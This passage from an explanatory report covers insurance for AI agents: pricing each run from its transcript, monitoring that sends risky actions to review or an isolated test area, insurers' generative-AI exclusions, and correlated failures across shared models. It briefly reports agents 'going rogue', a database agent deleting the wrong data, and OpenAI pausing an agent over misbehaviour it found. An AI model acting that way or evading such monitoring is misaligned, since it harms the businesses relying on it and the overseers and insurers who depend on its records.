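The difficult part is estimating the probability of failure. Trout and colleagues want to use test results until insurers have enough claims data. This could work for a customer-service agent that invents a refund policy once in 200 conversations, but not for a failure that happens once in a million tasks. Even after 10,000 runs without a failure, the database agent's insurer couldn't rule out 30,000 failures costing $3 billion.

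*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each run from its transcript, the customer and the assets the agent could damage. Among simulated customers, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 under a flat price for each product to $569. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

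The losses in that simulation came from the researchers' own rules, not from real claims, so the $569 does not measure how accurate the method would be in practice. When they tested their risk score on 5,000 real coding transcripts, it ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study found that accurate prices alone do not prevent losses. It also used the transcript while the agent was working to decide when to send an action for review or to an isolated test area, doing so only when the expected saving exceeded the cost. On 1,000 real coding transcripts, this cut the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a startup called Harbor plans to sell a similar combination. It would monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions and insure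 the remaining risk.

### What insurers exclude

Many business policies have covered AI losses by default because their wording did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they have begun to remove it. In January 2026, Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover harm that a business does to others. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from products and completed work.

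Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, the forms define generative AI broadly enough to include systems that write code. They would therefore probably apply to the database agent. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, said in an interview that many businesses have lost AI cover without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

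Cyber insurers have been more reluctant to exclude AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies. A difficult case is an agent that does damage with access its owner deliberately gave it, because many cyber policies are written for damage by an attacker or an unauthorised user.

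Insurers are especially worried about one fault affecting many customers. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about 100 claims, or $10 million. If they all depend on one model that fails either for everyone or for no one, the average loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. Signing up more customers doesn't reduce this risk. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and they recommend excluding losses that originate in a supplier's model from coverage.

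The insurer needs detailed records to apply such an exclusion. If the database agent deletes the wrong data, the insurer has to establish whether the model made the mistake or the developer's software gave it bad instructions. To find out, an adjuster might run the same prompt on the model without that software. If the developer did not log the prompt, neither the insurer nor the developer can prove its case.

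Some insurance policies are written specifically for AI, but Trout and colleagues put their upper limit at about $50 million. That could cover ordinary failures of the database agent, but only a twentieth of the $1 billion disaster.

### Have these demands changed a deployment?

There is little direct evidence that an insurer's or a court's demand for records has delayed the release of an AI agent. The clearest delays have followed developers' own discoveries. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra in August 2026 because of concerns about cyberattacks. NPR (2026) reported that the company was slowing development to strengthen its safety protections. OpenAI also paused its long-running agent because of misbehaviour it had found itself.

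Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. In another, more than 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. These answers suggest that insurance could speed up deployment, but they do not show that it has.

The closest thing to an example comes from ElevenLabs, which makes and sells voice agents. The company says that its safety certification and the insurance it makes possible give businesses the confidence to use its agents in critical work, and that adoption is accelerating. But business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, so the company's sales might have risen just as fast without the certification.
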